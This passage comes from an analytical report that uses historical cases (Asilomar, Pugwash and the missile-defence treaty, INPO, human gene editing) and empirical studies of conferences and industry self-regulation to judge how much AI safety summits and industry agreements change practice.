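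Wright says the organisers also had to exclude future military, industrial and medical uses, because those raised the most fundamental questions. The historian Matthew Cobb similarly criticises them for deliberately keeping biological weapons off the agenda. One could reply that states were dealing with weapons separately, since the Biological Weapons Convention came into effect a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Still, a narrow agenda made agreement easier. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees the meeting's legacy more in scientists governing themselves than in any particular rule.

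People often recommend Asilomar as a model for AI. Quartz, for instance, compares Berg's group to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The comparison holds for experts going public with their doubts, but not for imposing rules afterward. Public agencies paid for most of the biology, so they could attach conditions to their grants. Private companies pay for the most capable AI models, and the NIH rules did not reach private companies doing genetic engineering. Grace's findings also suggest that the biologists worried about fairly immediate accidents, whereas many of the worries about AI concern systems that do not exist yet.

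### Pugwash and the treaty on missile defence

The Pugwash Conferences, first held in 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Canada, brought together elite scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Their best-known claim to influence is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against nuclear missiles.

Defences against nuclear warheads can be worth banning because they give both sides a reason to strike first in a crisis. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 200. If one side strikes first and destroys 800 enemy warheads, its defence can stop the 200 fired back. Without defences, those 200 would devastate the attacker, so striking first would gain it nothing. Defences also feed an arms race, because the cheapest way to counter them is to build more warheads.

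*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), published in Haas's journal issue on expert communities, traces this argument to a group of strategists and science advisers within the United States. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, had directed the staff of a government study of defence, which convinced him that no defence could prevent an enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war. The American government adopted the group's ideas as its basis for negotiation, and the ideas also spread to the Soviet Union. Adler adds that the group was made up of several factions, united mainly against common rivals. If so, experts may not need to agree as fully as Haas's definition requires to influence policy.

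The argument reached Moscow partly through Pugwash. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, gives much of the credit to a smaller US-Soviet study group, which scientists proposed at a Pugwash conference in Moscow in 1960. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led the American side from 1962 to 1975. In Kubbig's view, the large conferences opened communication, but the scientists needed a smaller group to have a political effect.

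The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case for influence in *Unarmed Forces*, using evidence from the Soviet side. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* later checked that evidence step by step. The evidence is best for the claim that the meetings changed minds. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was apparently deeply sceptical of the American argument. He was more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with American scientists, and two Americans who knew him attributed the change to those meetings. Soviet scientists could have read the argument in American journals, but there it concerned American interests and came from people they had no particular reason to trust.

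The evidence for what happened next is weaker. Some of the Soviet scientists had access to Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and to the small group that decided arms policy. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group in December 1967. But Rani found very little evidence of what the scientists told the leaders, or what advice the leaders received from anyone. Soviet negotiators did later use the American argument, though perhaps only because they knew the Americans would like it.

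The Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms agreement to improve relations, and they may have decided that their own defences would never work, in which case they gave up almost nothing by signing. Rani thinks it about equally likely that all the leaders' technical advisers had given up on the technology and that some were still optimistic. The scientists' warnings would have been decisive only in the second case. An even chance of decisive influence is impressive for a series of conferences, but Rani's conclusion that unofficial dialogue "can have very large effects" is rather stronger than that estimate supports.

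On the American side, state interests explain most of the timing. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) traces the debate inside the Nixon administration. In March 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird proposed a missile defence with a dozen sites. In August the Senate approved the first phase only because the vice president broke a 50-50 tie. Laird and his deputy concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest, so they began to favour strict limits to hold the Soviet Union to the level that Congress would allow the United States. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviets immediately accepted in principle.

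When Congress later looked more willing to pay, Laird's department asked for four American sites for every Soviet one. So the officials who had accepted limits wanted an advantage, and had not become convinced that missile defences were dangerous. When the Soviets insisted on equality, Nixon settled for two sites each.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Maurer explains why Washington offered low limits, while Evangelista explains why Moscow, which had rebuffed talks in the mid-1960s, accepted them so quickly. Scientists may also have influenced Washington, though more through a public dispute than through conferences. In slides published by Pugwash (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel recalls that the army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities. Until residents objected, Congress did not listen to the scientists who said that an enemy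 could easily defeat the system.

Historians are cautious about how much influence they credit to Pugwash. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, explain that many records are still secret and that informal talks leave few traces. They consider it arguable that Pugwash influenced the climate of opinion, and only possible that it influenced policy directly. Some critics have treated scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Supporters can cite acknowledgments from Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev, but politicians can easily thank scientists in public even if the scientists had little influence on them.

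The treaty's effect on risk is also uncertain. Rani doubts that it slowed the arms race much, because the Soviet stockpile kept growing fast and neither country had near-term plans for a full national defence. The treaty was part of the first arms-control deal between the two countries, and its larger benefit was probably that it made later deals easier to negotiate.

But Pugwash was cheap. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* reports that the American branch estimated it needed $50,000 in 1963, about $500,000 in today's money, and usually had to manage on half that. Even a modest chance that Pugwash helped secure the treaty would justify that sum.

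### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor core at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to obeying the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). That December the power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

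The nuclear companies had an unusually strong common interest in preventing accidents, because another one at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. The title of Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk. Their fear would have been of little use without a way to identify careless operators.

The best description of INPO's inspections comes from *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), in which the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill recommended INPO to oil companies as a model. At the time, INPO covered 66 sites with 104 reactors belonging to 26 companies, and it inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 people studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the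 rest were staff from other companies who joined for that inspection only. They watched crews handle simulated emergencies and avoided checklists, which INPO thought would encourage people to tick boxes.

INPO then gave the site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and read out every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. About 40 percent of sites got a 1. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

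The grades also affected insurance premiums, because the industry's insurer charged well-rated plants less. The insurer could look at the grades but couldn't keep copies. No company had tried to leave INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer an equivalent form of oversight and would probably have lost its cover. INPO did not publish its results, but it met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

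The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's private pressure depended on the regulator. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep at work, but the company's management survived these reports for years. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down, and in 1988 INPO helped get the company's leaders dismissed. The oil-spill commission treats this as the moment when INPO earned its standing in the industry, although peer pressure had failed until the NRC closed the plant.

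The usual evidence of INPO's success is that reactors became more reliable. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time a year after the accident, and more than 90 percent of the time in the three years before 2010. Reliability and safety tend to go together because a badly run plant breaks down often, but reliability is an imperfect measure of safety, since a company can also keep a reactor running by postponing repairs.

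INPO is also only one of several possible causes. The NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout, and operators gained thirty years of experience. The starting figure may have been unusually low because it comes from just after an accident, when plants had changes to make. Companies also had a financial incentive to keep reactors running, because a reactor costs almost as much to own when idle as when running. That incentive grew in the late 1990s, when several states opened their electricity markets to competition. Every company that ran a reactor belonged to INPO, so there is no outside group whose record might help separate these causes. The improved grades are also INPO's own judgments of its members.

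The power industry offers one rough comparison. Electric utilities also persuaded the government not to regulate coal ash, a toxic waste, and followed a voluntary plan instead. The oil-spill commission recounts that a dam in Tennessee gave way in 2008 and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants, so it took part both in INPO's inspections, which a regulator backed, and in the voluntary coal-ash plan, which had no regulator. Nuclear power differs from coal ash in many other ways, but the contrast makes it hard to credit the nuclear outcome to the industry's character alone.

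That history makes recent changes worrying. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that the NRC has cited the industry's strong safety culture to defend a plan to reduce inspections. If that culture depends partly on inspections, reducing them could weaken it. The industry is also becoming less compact. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place says INPO has had little communication with some new reactor vendors, many of which make very small reactors.

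### Human gene editing

In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China hosted a three-day summit in Washington on editing human genes. A new technique called CRISPR had made it cheap and fairly easy to cut DNA at a chosen place, so a clinic could in principle alter an embryo and, through it, the child's descendants. *Trust in Science* notes that the preparations closely followed the 1970s pattern of informal discussions, a published call for a ban, and then a conference. Berg and David Baltimore, who had both organised Asilomar, sat on the summit's organising committee.

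The committee approved of research on embryos, provided that nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. It wrote that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus", and that any such use would also need proper regulation. Relias Media's *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire possibilities* quotes the committee as saying that no proposed use met these conditions and that the question should be revisited regularly. The committee issued the statement on its own behalf, and Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* points out that the organisers had not designed the summit to produce agreement among participants.

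In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. The public had not known of the pregnancy. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had co-hosted the 2015 meeting, and in the Royal Society's *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015) its president joined the other hosts in welcoming the committee's statement. But neither the academy nor the committee had any power over a researcher in Shenzhen. A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison more than a year after the twins were born.

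Nobody knows how many laboratories would have tried the same thing without the summit's statement. It may have discouraged dozens, so one violation doesn't show that the summit achieved nothing. But when a single violation is enough to do the damage, a norm can fail even if nearly everyone respects it, and this violator had little reason to expect that anyone would stop him in time.

### What separates the cases

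| Case | Who had to hold back | Agreement on the danger | Could others see a violation? | Who could punish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, many on public grants | Near-unanimous on containment, less on which work was risky | Partly, through local committees | NIH, by withholding money |
| Missile defence | Two governments | Grew in the 1960s, but remained incomplete | Largely, though permitted tests left room for cheating | Nobody, but the other side could build too |
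| Nuclear power | 26 companies in 2010 | Strong after the accident | Yes, through regular inspections | The regulator and the insurer |
| Gene editing | Any laboratory with embryos and CRISPR | Shared on safety, disputed on whether editing could ever be right | Not in time | National authorities, unevenly |

The most useful comparison is between recombinant DNA and gene editing, because the field, the type of meeting and some of the organisers were the same. The most important difference is probably that in the 1970s a funder made the scientists' statement a condition of its grants, while in 2015 no single body could do that for laboratories around the world. CRISPR was also easier to use, and couples who wanted children gave doctors a motive that was absent from the earlier research.

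The missile treaty, the NIH guidelines and INPO all gave a potential violator something to lose, unlike the gene-editing summit. The number of participants matters less by itself than one might expect. Recombinant DNA rules eventually covered many laboratories, and most of them had reason to comply. An agreement also does not always need an enforcer. Nobody could fine a superpower for breaking the missile treaty, yet it lasted thirty years, until the United States used the treaty's withdrawal clause in 2002. Each government knew that if it built a large defence, the other would probably notice and respond. This matches the theory of repeated games, in which cooperation survives if a rival can detect cheating quickly.

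Agreement that a technology is dangerous seems to help people begin to restrain it, but does not sustain that restraint. The gene-editing scientists largely agreed that the technique was unsafe, but this did not prevent the births of gene-edited babies. Laird never accepted that missile defences were dangerous, yet the treaty he reluctantly went along with still held.

Even admirers of these arrangements doubt that other industries could easily copy them. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* lists what would stop drilling companies from copying INPO: there are many more drilling companies than nuclear utilities, they use more varied technology, they worry about trade secrets, and meetings of their executives could raise antitrust problems that regulated utilities hardly face.

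### The trouble with famous cases

Four cases are too few to show which of the four conditions matters most, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. The cases are also a biased sample. Historians write about Asilomar and Pugwash because something important seemed to follow from them, and they rarely write books about conferences that changed nothing.

Suppose experts on dangerous technologies have held 100 meetings, five of which changed policy. A historian who studies only those five finds that the participants in each trusted one another and knew people in government. If 60 of the 95 failures had the same two features, only 5 of the 65 meetings with both succeeded, or about 8 percent. The features may well be necessary for success, but they would be a poor basis for expecting the next meeting to work.

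A commenter on Rani's report raised this objection, and Rani reasonably replied that the aim was to learn how much a dialogue can achieve at its best, which matters if a few big successes account for most of the value of these meetings. It makes sense to start with the most promising case for that purpose. But a funder would also need to know how rare big successes are, and can't learn that from a single one.

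Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked more broadly for cases where private actors had limited a risky technology with little help from government. It found only six that seemed somewhat similar to AI development, including Asilomar and an effort by physicists in 1939. Such efforts seemed more likely when the risk was obvious, the field was small, respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals supported them, and the government looked ready to step in. Some of these conditions hold for AI, since there are few developers and governments have begun to step in. These conditions make an effort more likely to start, but the gene-editing summit shows that starting one doesn't guarantee success.

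Adding a well-known failure to three apparent successes reduces the bias only slightly, because the births made the 2015 summit famous too. Meetings that neither succeeded nor failed dramatically are still missing, and they are probably the most common kind. The commenter who raised the objection with Rani also suggested listing every major unofficial dialogue, or comparing Pugwash with a similar conference to see how the outcomes differed. Case histories are useful for showing how a meeting could change practice, such as through a grant condition, an insurance premium or a trusted colleague's argument. Estimating how often that happens requires including the unremarkable cases as well.

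## Experiments and statistical studies outside AI

Estimating how often meetings change what people do requires comparing people who met with similar people who did not, or companies that joined an industry association with similar companies that did not. The few studies outside AI that make such comparisons find that conferences create working relationships and help ideas spread, though the effects are modest. Evidence on industry associations that don't check their members is less encouraging.

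### A hurricane in New Orleans

People who attend a conference may be more ambitious than those who stay at home, or may already plan to work with someone they will see there. A natural experiment avoids this problem by comparing similar groups that were separated by an outside event rather than by their own choices. In August 2012, the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans with less than 48 hours' notice because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. About 3,000 people had been due to present. The programme had already been published, so researchers could later identify who would have been there.

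*Lost in the Storm*, by Campos, de Leon and McQuillin, uses the programme to estimate how many collaborations the cancellation prevented. The comparison group is the Midwest Political Science Association's meeting, a similar conference held every April. In a hypothetical example, 17 percent of people at a normal American meeting later write a paper with another participant, and the figure for the cancelled meeting is 16 percent. Over the same period, the Midwest figure rises from 14 to 15 percent. The American figure fell by one point when it should have risen by one, so the cancellation lowered it by two points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two conferences would have followed the same trend without the hurricane.

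The study covered 17,467 academics at eight meetings between 2009 and 2012. It counted joint work that appeared at least a year after each meeting and excluded pairs who were already presenting a paper together. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (De Leon and McQuillin, 2020) used the same cancellation to study what happened to the conference papers. The intervals below are calculated from the standard errors in the two studies.

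| Outcome | Average over all meetings | Change due to cancellation, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote with another participant | 15.6% | −2.4 | −4.1 to −0.7 |
| … from a different institution | 12.1% | −2.2 | −3.8 to −0.6 |
| … from the same institution | 5.8% | −0.9 | −2.1 to +0.4 |
| … working on the same broad theme | 4.9% | −2.5 | −3.8 to −1.1 |
| … from the same session | 1.8% | −0.2 | −1.0 to +0.6 |
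| Conference paper cited within four years | 18.7% | −5.7 | −11.2 to −0.1 |

The cancellation made people about 16 percent less likely to write with another participant. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reported 548 joint papers instead of an expected 624, but the study counted pairs of co-authors rather than papers. The drop was clearest among people who worked on related subjects at different institutions and had few other chances to meet.

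People from the cancelled meeting did not publish measurably less overall (an estimated loss of 0.01 papers per person, with a standard error of 0.02), so they probably found other co-authors. The cancellation mainly affected whom they worked with. It may also have led to worse matches, since pairs from the cancelled meeting published in journals that ranked about five places lower on a list of 149. Campos and colleagues found that these participants were more likely to work within their existing circles, which supports this explanation.

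One weakness is that the hurricane cancelled only one conference, so anything else unusual about the 2012 meeting could have affected the result, however many academics the data include. For example, 1,109 academics had signed a petition to boycott the meeting because Louisiana did not recognise same-sex marriages, and only 30 of them registered. Campos and colleagues found no sign that the signatories went to the Midwest meeting instead, or that participants' publication records changed unusually that year, so the boycott probably does not explain much of the effect.

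The evidence on citations is less certain. Of the papers due to be presented at the cancelled meeting, 14.5 percent were cited within four years. About 20 percent would have been cited if the meeting had taken place, according to the estimate in the table. But when de Leon and McQuillin compared only papers with very similar authors, the estimated loss was 4.7 percentage points with a standard error of 3.6, which is compatible with no effect. They also found no clear effect on the chance of receiving five or more citations.

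These estimates cover only what people gain from meeting in person. Authors had already prepared their talks, and the association had mailed everyone a printed programme, so participants could still find out what others were working on. Less established authors seemed to benefit because the meeting helped them improve or finish their papers, which then attracted citations from outsiders as well as participants. Better-known authors gained citations mainly from people in their own session.

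Two more studies suggest that personal contact spreads ideas. *The effect of conference presentations on the diffusion of ideas* used data from a scheduling app at 25 computer science conferences and found that people were more likely to cite a paper they had marked as interesting if its presentation did not clash with another talk they wanted to hear. Tham (2018), in *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows*, studied scientists who served together on panels reviewing American medical grants. They cited each other more for up to ten years afterwards, and the effect grew with the number of times they had met. The panels may be a better guide than a large conference to what a network of testing institutes could achieve, because panel members meet repeatedly to judge the same material.

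### Randomly assigned rooms

For *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues worked with Harvard Medical School to build an experiment into a competition for medical imaging grants. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. The organisers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of 28 to 43 people, where they spent 90 minutes discussing one another's ideas beside posters. Afterwards everyone received a booklet of all participants' posters and contact details, so people in different rooms differed only in whom they had met.

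Of 19,962 pairs who attended on the same night but in different rooms, 33 (about 0.16 percent) later applied for a grant together. Of 6,702 pairs in the same room, 19 (0.28 percent) did. The relative increase is about 75 percent, but this amounts to about eight additional pairs, because 11 of the same-room pairs would have applied together at the different-room rate.

The estimate is imprecise because there are so few pairs. The paper gives a 95 percent interval of 4 to 112 percent for the increase, but its basic estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, so a 95 percent interval should include zero. The published standard error implies an interval from a slight decrease to considerably more than a doubling.

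The meetings seem to have worked best for people with similar interests, as in political science. In 11 of the 19 same-room collaborations, both researchers worked in the same clinical area, compared with 9 of the 33 between researchers from different rooms. Reviewers did not score the same-room pairs' applications significantly differently, so there is no sign that the extra collaborations were better. Two-thirds of all applications included only one person who had attended the events.

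A longer meeting does not necessarily have a larger effect. In *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention*, early-career medical researchers attended week-long workshops designed to form new teams across disciplines. They later reported more grant proposals than the control group. But the workshops had no evident effect on the two main outcomes, readiness to collaborate and the size of participants' collaboration networks. Most participants were eager to collaborate from the start, which left little room for improvement. The trial's report suggests that such teams may need dedicated funding to last. At Harvard, up to $800,000 was available and applications were due within weeks, so even a brief conversation could quickly lead to joint work.

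### When scientists choose to attend

*Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) examines 15 Gordon Research Conferences held between 1992 and 1995. Each week-long meeting brings roughly 80 to 150 scientists to a remote site to discuss one subject, which makes it more like a specialist workshop on AI safety than like the political scientists' huge convention. The study compares 1,254 attendees with 2,016 biologists who had similar interests and publication records but did not attend.

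Matching cannot remove every difference, because attendees may have been looking for collaborators. Chai and Freeman therefore also used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence attendance but should not otherwise affect the outcome, such as how far a scientist lived from the venue. Among scientists who had never worked with another attendee, they estimated that going to the conference increased joint papers with other attendees by 9.4 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 percent. The percentage applies to one plus the number of papers, so for someone starting with none, the increase is about a tenth of a paper a year.

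The estimate was 19.5 percent for scientists who already had collaborators at the conference, but its interval runs from almost zero to 43 percent. The study found no clear effect for the two groups combined. The total number of collaborations, including those with non-attendees, also did not change significantly.

Correcting for self-selection greatly reduced the estimated effect. A simpler model without the correction implied that attendance increased collaboration more than tenfold among scientists with no earlier ties. The two models measure the increase differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an organiser who only counted attendees' later joint papers could greatly exaggerate a conference's effect. Even the corrected estimates depend on doubtful assumptions. Two of the other factors used to predict attendance, the length of a scientist's career and how closely the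 scientist's profile resembled the average attendee's, could easily affect collaboration directly.

Chai and Freeman also interviewed 18 life scientists. A British molecular biologist said a conference talk had made a neglected theory seem worth "a few experiments". A French scientist had heard about microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes, before anyone published on them. These are only anecdotes, but the British scientist's story comes closer to showing a change in laboratory practice than the publication data could.

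### When international contact breaks down

The First World War interrupted scientific contact on a much larger scale. International meetings stopped, foreign journals arrived late, and after the war Allied scientists excluded German and Austrian colleagues from many international bodies. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used this collapse as a natural experiment. They compared scientists in fields that had relied heavily on foreign research before the war with those in fields that had relied on it less. Scientists who lost more access to foreign research became less productive. De Leon and McQuillin call the study a compelling demonstration of what scientific meetings were worth before digital communication.

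However, it cannot separate the effect of missing meetings from the effect of reduced access to journals. A physicist who missed a congress in 1920 might also have waited months to read about the results. Today a researcher in Beijing can read a paper from San Francisco on the day it appears, so a similar break in personal contact would probably do less damage. It would mostly cut off unpublished knowledge. That could still be a serious loss in AI safety, because companies keep many of their test results and attack methods confidential.

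### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

An industry association that promises safer behaviour has a harder task than a conference, because it has to get companies to do things that cost them money. The best-studied attempt is Responsible Care, which began among Canadian chemical companies in the 1980s. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to codes on issues such as pollution and plant safety, but in the early years they did not need outside certification.

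King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the Responsible Care programme with other American chemical companies, using the toxic releases that federal law required plants to report. They found no evidence that members reduced their pollution faster than non-members, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, took more care to compare similar plants and found that plants owned by members polluted more than comparable plants owned by non-members.

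An association with weak entry rules can end up with poor results through adverse selection, because it attracts the companies with the worst records. Suppose six companies have safety records worth 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 points. Customers can see which companies belong to the association but not their individual records, so they credit every member with the members' average. A company can leave and prove its own record through a private audit that costs the equivalent of 25 points.

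If all six join, the average is 50. The best company can get 75 by leaving and the second-best can get 55, so both leave. The average falls to 30, and the company with a record of 60 leaves because it can get 35 on its own. The average is then 20. The company with a record of 40 would get only 15 by leaving, so it stays, and so do the two worst. The association is left with the worst half of the industry, though no company has changed its behaviour.

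If the association instead inspects applicants and admits only those with a record of at least 60, its three members average 80 and none of them can do better by leaving. The entry rule determines whether the association consists of the three best or the three worst of the same six companies.

This kind of sorting can bias comparisons between members and other companies. Members will look worse if poor performers join, even if the association does no harm, and better if it admits only good performers, even if it does nothing. King and Lenox therefore compared how quickly companies improved as well as how much they polluted. Even with a good entry rule, a company can relax its efforts once admitted. Preventing that requires continued inspection and the possibility of expulsion or another penalty, as the nuclear industry's institute had with its regular grades and link to insurance.

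The American chemical association later required outside auditors to certify members' management systems. Certification could discourage the worst companies from joining and make it harder for members to ignore the codes. But a company can have well-documented procedures and still pollute heavily, so the value of a certificate depends on what the auditor examines.

The evidence on Responsible Care is also mixed. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that the programme reduced accidents at members' plants. An accident can destroy a company's equipment, kill its workers and damage the whole industry's reputation, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. An association without strong checks may therefore help members do what is already in their interest, such as preventing explosions, but do little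 about harm they can pass on to others. This explanation is plausible, but neither study set out to test it.

### From scientists and chemical plants to AI companies

The conference studies apply better to individual AI safety researchers than to companies. The cancelled political science meeting would have brought together about 8.8 million possible pairs of participants, most of them strangers. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, which makes only 15 pairs of companies, and their safety teams already know of one another. Two young evaluators building similar tests in Singapore and London might well need a conference to find each other. Among the Gordon attendees, junior scientists were about 64 percent more likely than senior ones to form collaborations with other participants, but junior scientists were less likely to attend. A safety meeting that invites only famous researchers may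 therefore miss the people who would gain most from it.

Competition weakens the comparison further. Two academics who write a paper together both get credit, but a company that shares a discovery may help a rival. Chai and Freeman warn that companies exchange information less freely than academics do, to protect their intellectual property, and may need senior managers to approve any formal collaboration. They also cite earlier research that found more alliances between firms that sat on the same technical committees. So contact can lead companies to cooperate, at least when both expect to profit.

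None of the conference studies measured safety practice. A citation suggests that someone knows about an idea, and a joint grant application shows that two people want to work together. Managers and budgets also affect whether an evaluator who hears of a better method uses it, and the studies did not examine either.

Responsible Care is a closer match because it asked competing companies to change costly behaviour. But it covered a large industry in which customers and neighbours could not easily judge each company. Governments and journalists can follow each of the few frontier developers, which makes it harder for a company with poor safety practices to use membership to hide them. The Frontier Model Forum's entry requirement on safety reviews also gives it some protection against adverse selection. The Seoul commitments, which asked companies for promises without independent inspection,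 look more like the early version of Responsible Care.

King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims because the law required plants to report their toxic releases, whether or not their owners had joined the programme. No equivalent measure of risk covers every AI developer. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents may eventually supply some of this data, though the number of reports will partly reflect how hard each company looks for problems.

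Organisers of AI safety meetings could produce better evidence. Suppose a workshop on testing methods has 200 suitable applicants and 100 places. The organisers could choose attendees by lottery and, six months later, ask all 200 applicants whether they had changed a test, requesting the old and new versions as proof. If 35 percent of attendees and 20 percent of the other applicants had changed a test, the 15-point difference would be about 2.4 times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. A lottery like this could show whether meetings change the work of the people who run the tests, but six companies would be too few for a similar experiment on companies.

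## The documentary record of the AI summits

Researchers can't randomly assign attendance at the AI summits, so the main evidence on them consists of declarations, lists of signatories, press releases and news reports. These documents can show who signed, exactly what they promised and the order of events, but not why a government signed or whether a company that kept a promise would have done the same thing without making it.

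| Summit | Who signed | What they promised on safety | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 governments, including China and the United States | A scientific report; in a smaller session, testing before release | The report, state institutes, and testing agreements from 2024 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU; separately, sixteen companies | Cooperation between institutes; company safety frameworks | The Network, in November 2024; published frameworks |
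| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, but not the United States or Britain | To keep working on transparency and information integrity | No documented change in safety practice |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations | Nothing concrete in the declaration | No documented change in safety practice |

The number of signatories grew as the promises got weaker.

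### Bletchley and Seoul

Rishi Sunak said in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that all the world's leading AI powers had signed the Bletchley Declaration. China signed it but was missing from the second day's session on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as the leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. The division between an American-aligned group and everyone else, which became obvious in 2026, therefore already existed on the second day of the first summit.

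Velasco and colleagues count the British and American safety institutes among the series' early achievements, but both countries would probably have founded some such body anyway. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that Sunak's government had set up months earlier, and the American one was meant to carry out work under an executive order that President Biden signed two days before the summit opened. Both governments announced their institutes around the time of the summit, and the fixed date probably hurried the announcements, since ministers like to have something to present at a summit.

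The case that the summits had an effect is stronger for the Network. In Seoul, the ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link their institutes. The Network first met that November, and nine of its ten founding members had signed the Seoul statement. The obvious alternative was separate agreements between pairs of institutes, which some governments also signed.

Velasco and colleagues note that the companies also agreed in Seoul to a deadline, undertaking to present their safety frameworks at the next summit, in Paris. They credit the regular schedule of summits with turning early discussions into firm commitments. A single conference can't do this. A chief executive who expects to meet the same ministers in nine months has a reason to arrive with a document, even if the ministers can't require one.

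### From safety to investment

The hosts of the Paris summit in February 2025 shifted its focus away from safety. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* links the shift to the new name, in which "action" replaced "safety" and largely meant getting people and companies to use AI. The programme had separate tracks for topics such as the future of work and culture. Writing shortly before the summit, Velasco and colleagues worried that a wider agenda would bring in many more technology companies and draw the talks into older disputes, such as how to regulate social media.

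The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* commended the first two summits for advancing cooperation on safety. The Paris summit was the deadline for the companies' promises, but the signatories wrote only that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic language, "note" is about the weakest way to acknowledge a text.

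News reports give different totals for how many signed. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reported 58 countries, while ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* reported 60 countries and organisations. The totals are consistent if the larger one includes the EU and the African Union Commission.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris summit declaration. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported that the British government complained the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with national security. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could hold the industry back. Judging by their stated reasons, Britain wanted a tougher declaration and the United States a looser one, a difference the list of signatories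 does not show. These may not have been their real reasons, and Britain may also have preferred not to sign something Washington had rejected.

The summits' subject changed partly because the host sets much of the agenda, and hosts want different things. Britain wanted to lead on safety. France has its own AI industry and wanted investment. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) describes India using the New Delhi summit to attract business and show off models trained on Indian data, at a time when automation threatened its outsourcing industry. The larger guest list probably mattered too. Countries without a frontier developer have no company to restrain and much to gain from cheap access to AI, so each round of invitations brought in more governments whose first concern was development. By the Paris summit, a new American administration openly hostile to regulation had also taken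 office.

Neither summit failed by its host's standards. Current AI, a fund for public-interest projects that began at the Paris summit, was still making agreements more than a year later, including one with the company Sakana AI that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) welcomed. But the fund's agreements are not a change in safety practice.

### Testing before release

Of all the summit promises, the one on testing has the longest paper trail. Sunak complained in his closing speech that until then the only people testing new AI models for safety had been the companies that made them. British officials then described the remedy in three different ways:

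- In the chair's summary, published by the UK government, countries and companies agreed to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released".
- In a UK government press release, they agreed that governments have a role "in seeing that external safety testing" takes place.
- In a statement to the UK Parliament, they agreed that models should undergo safety tests "both before and after they are rolled out", with no mention of who would run them.

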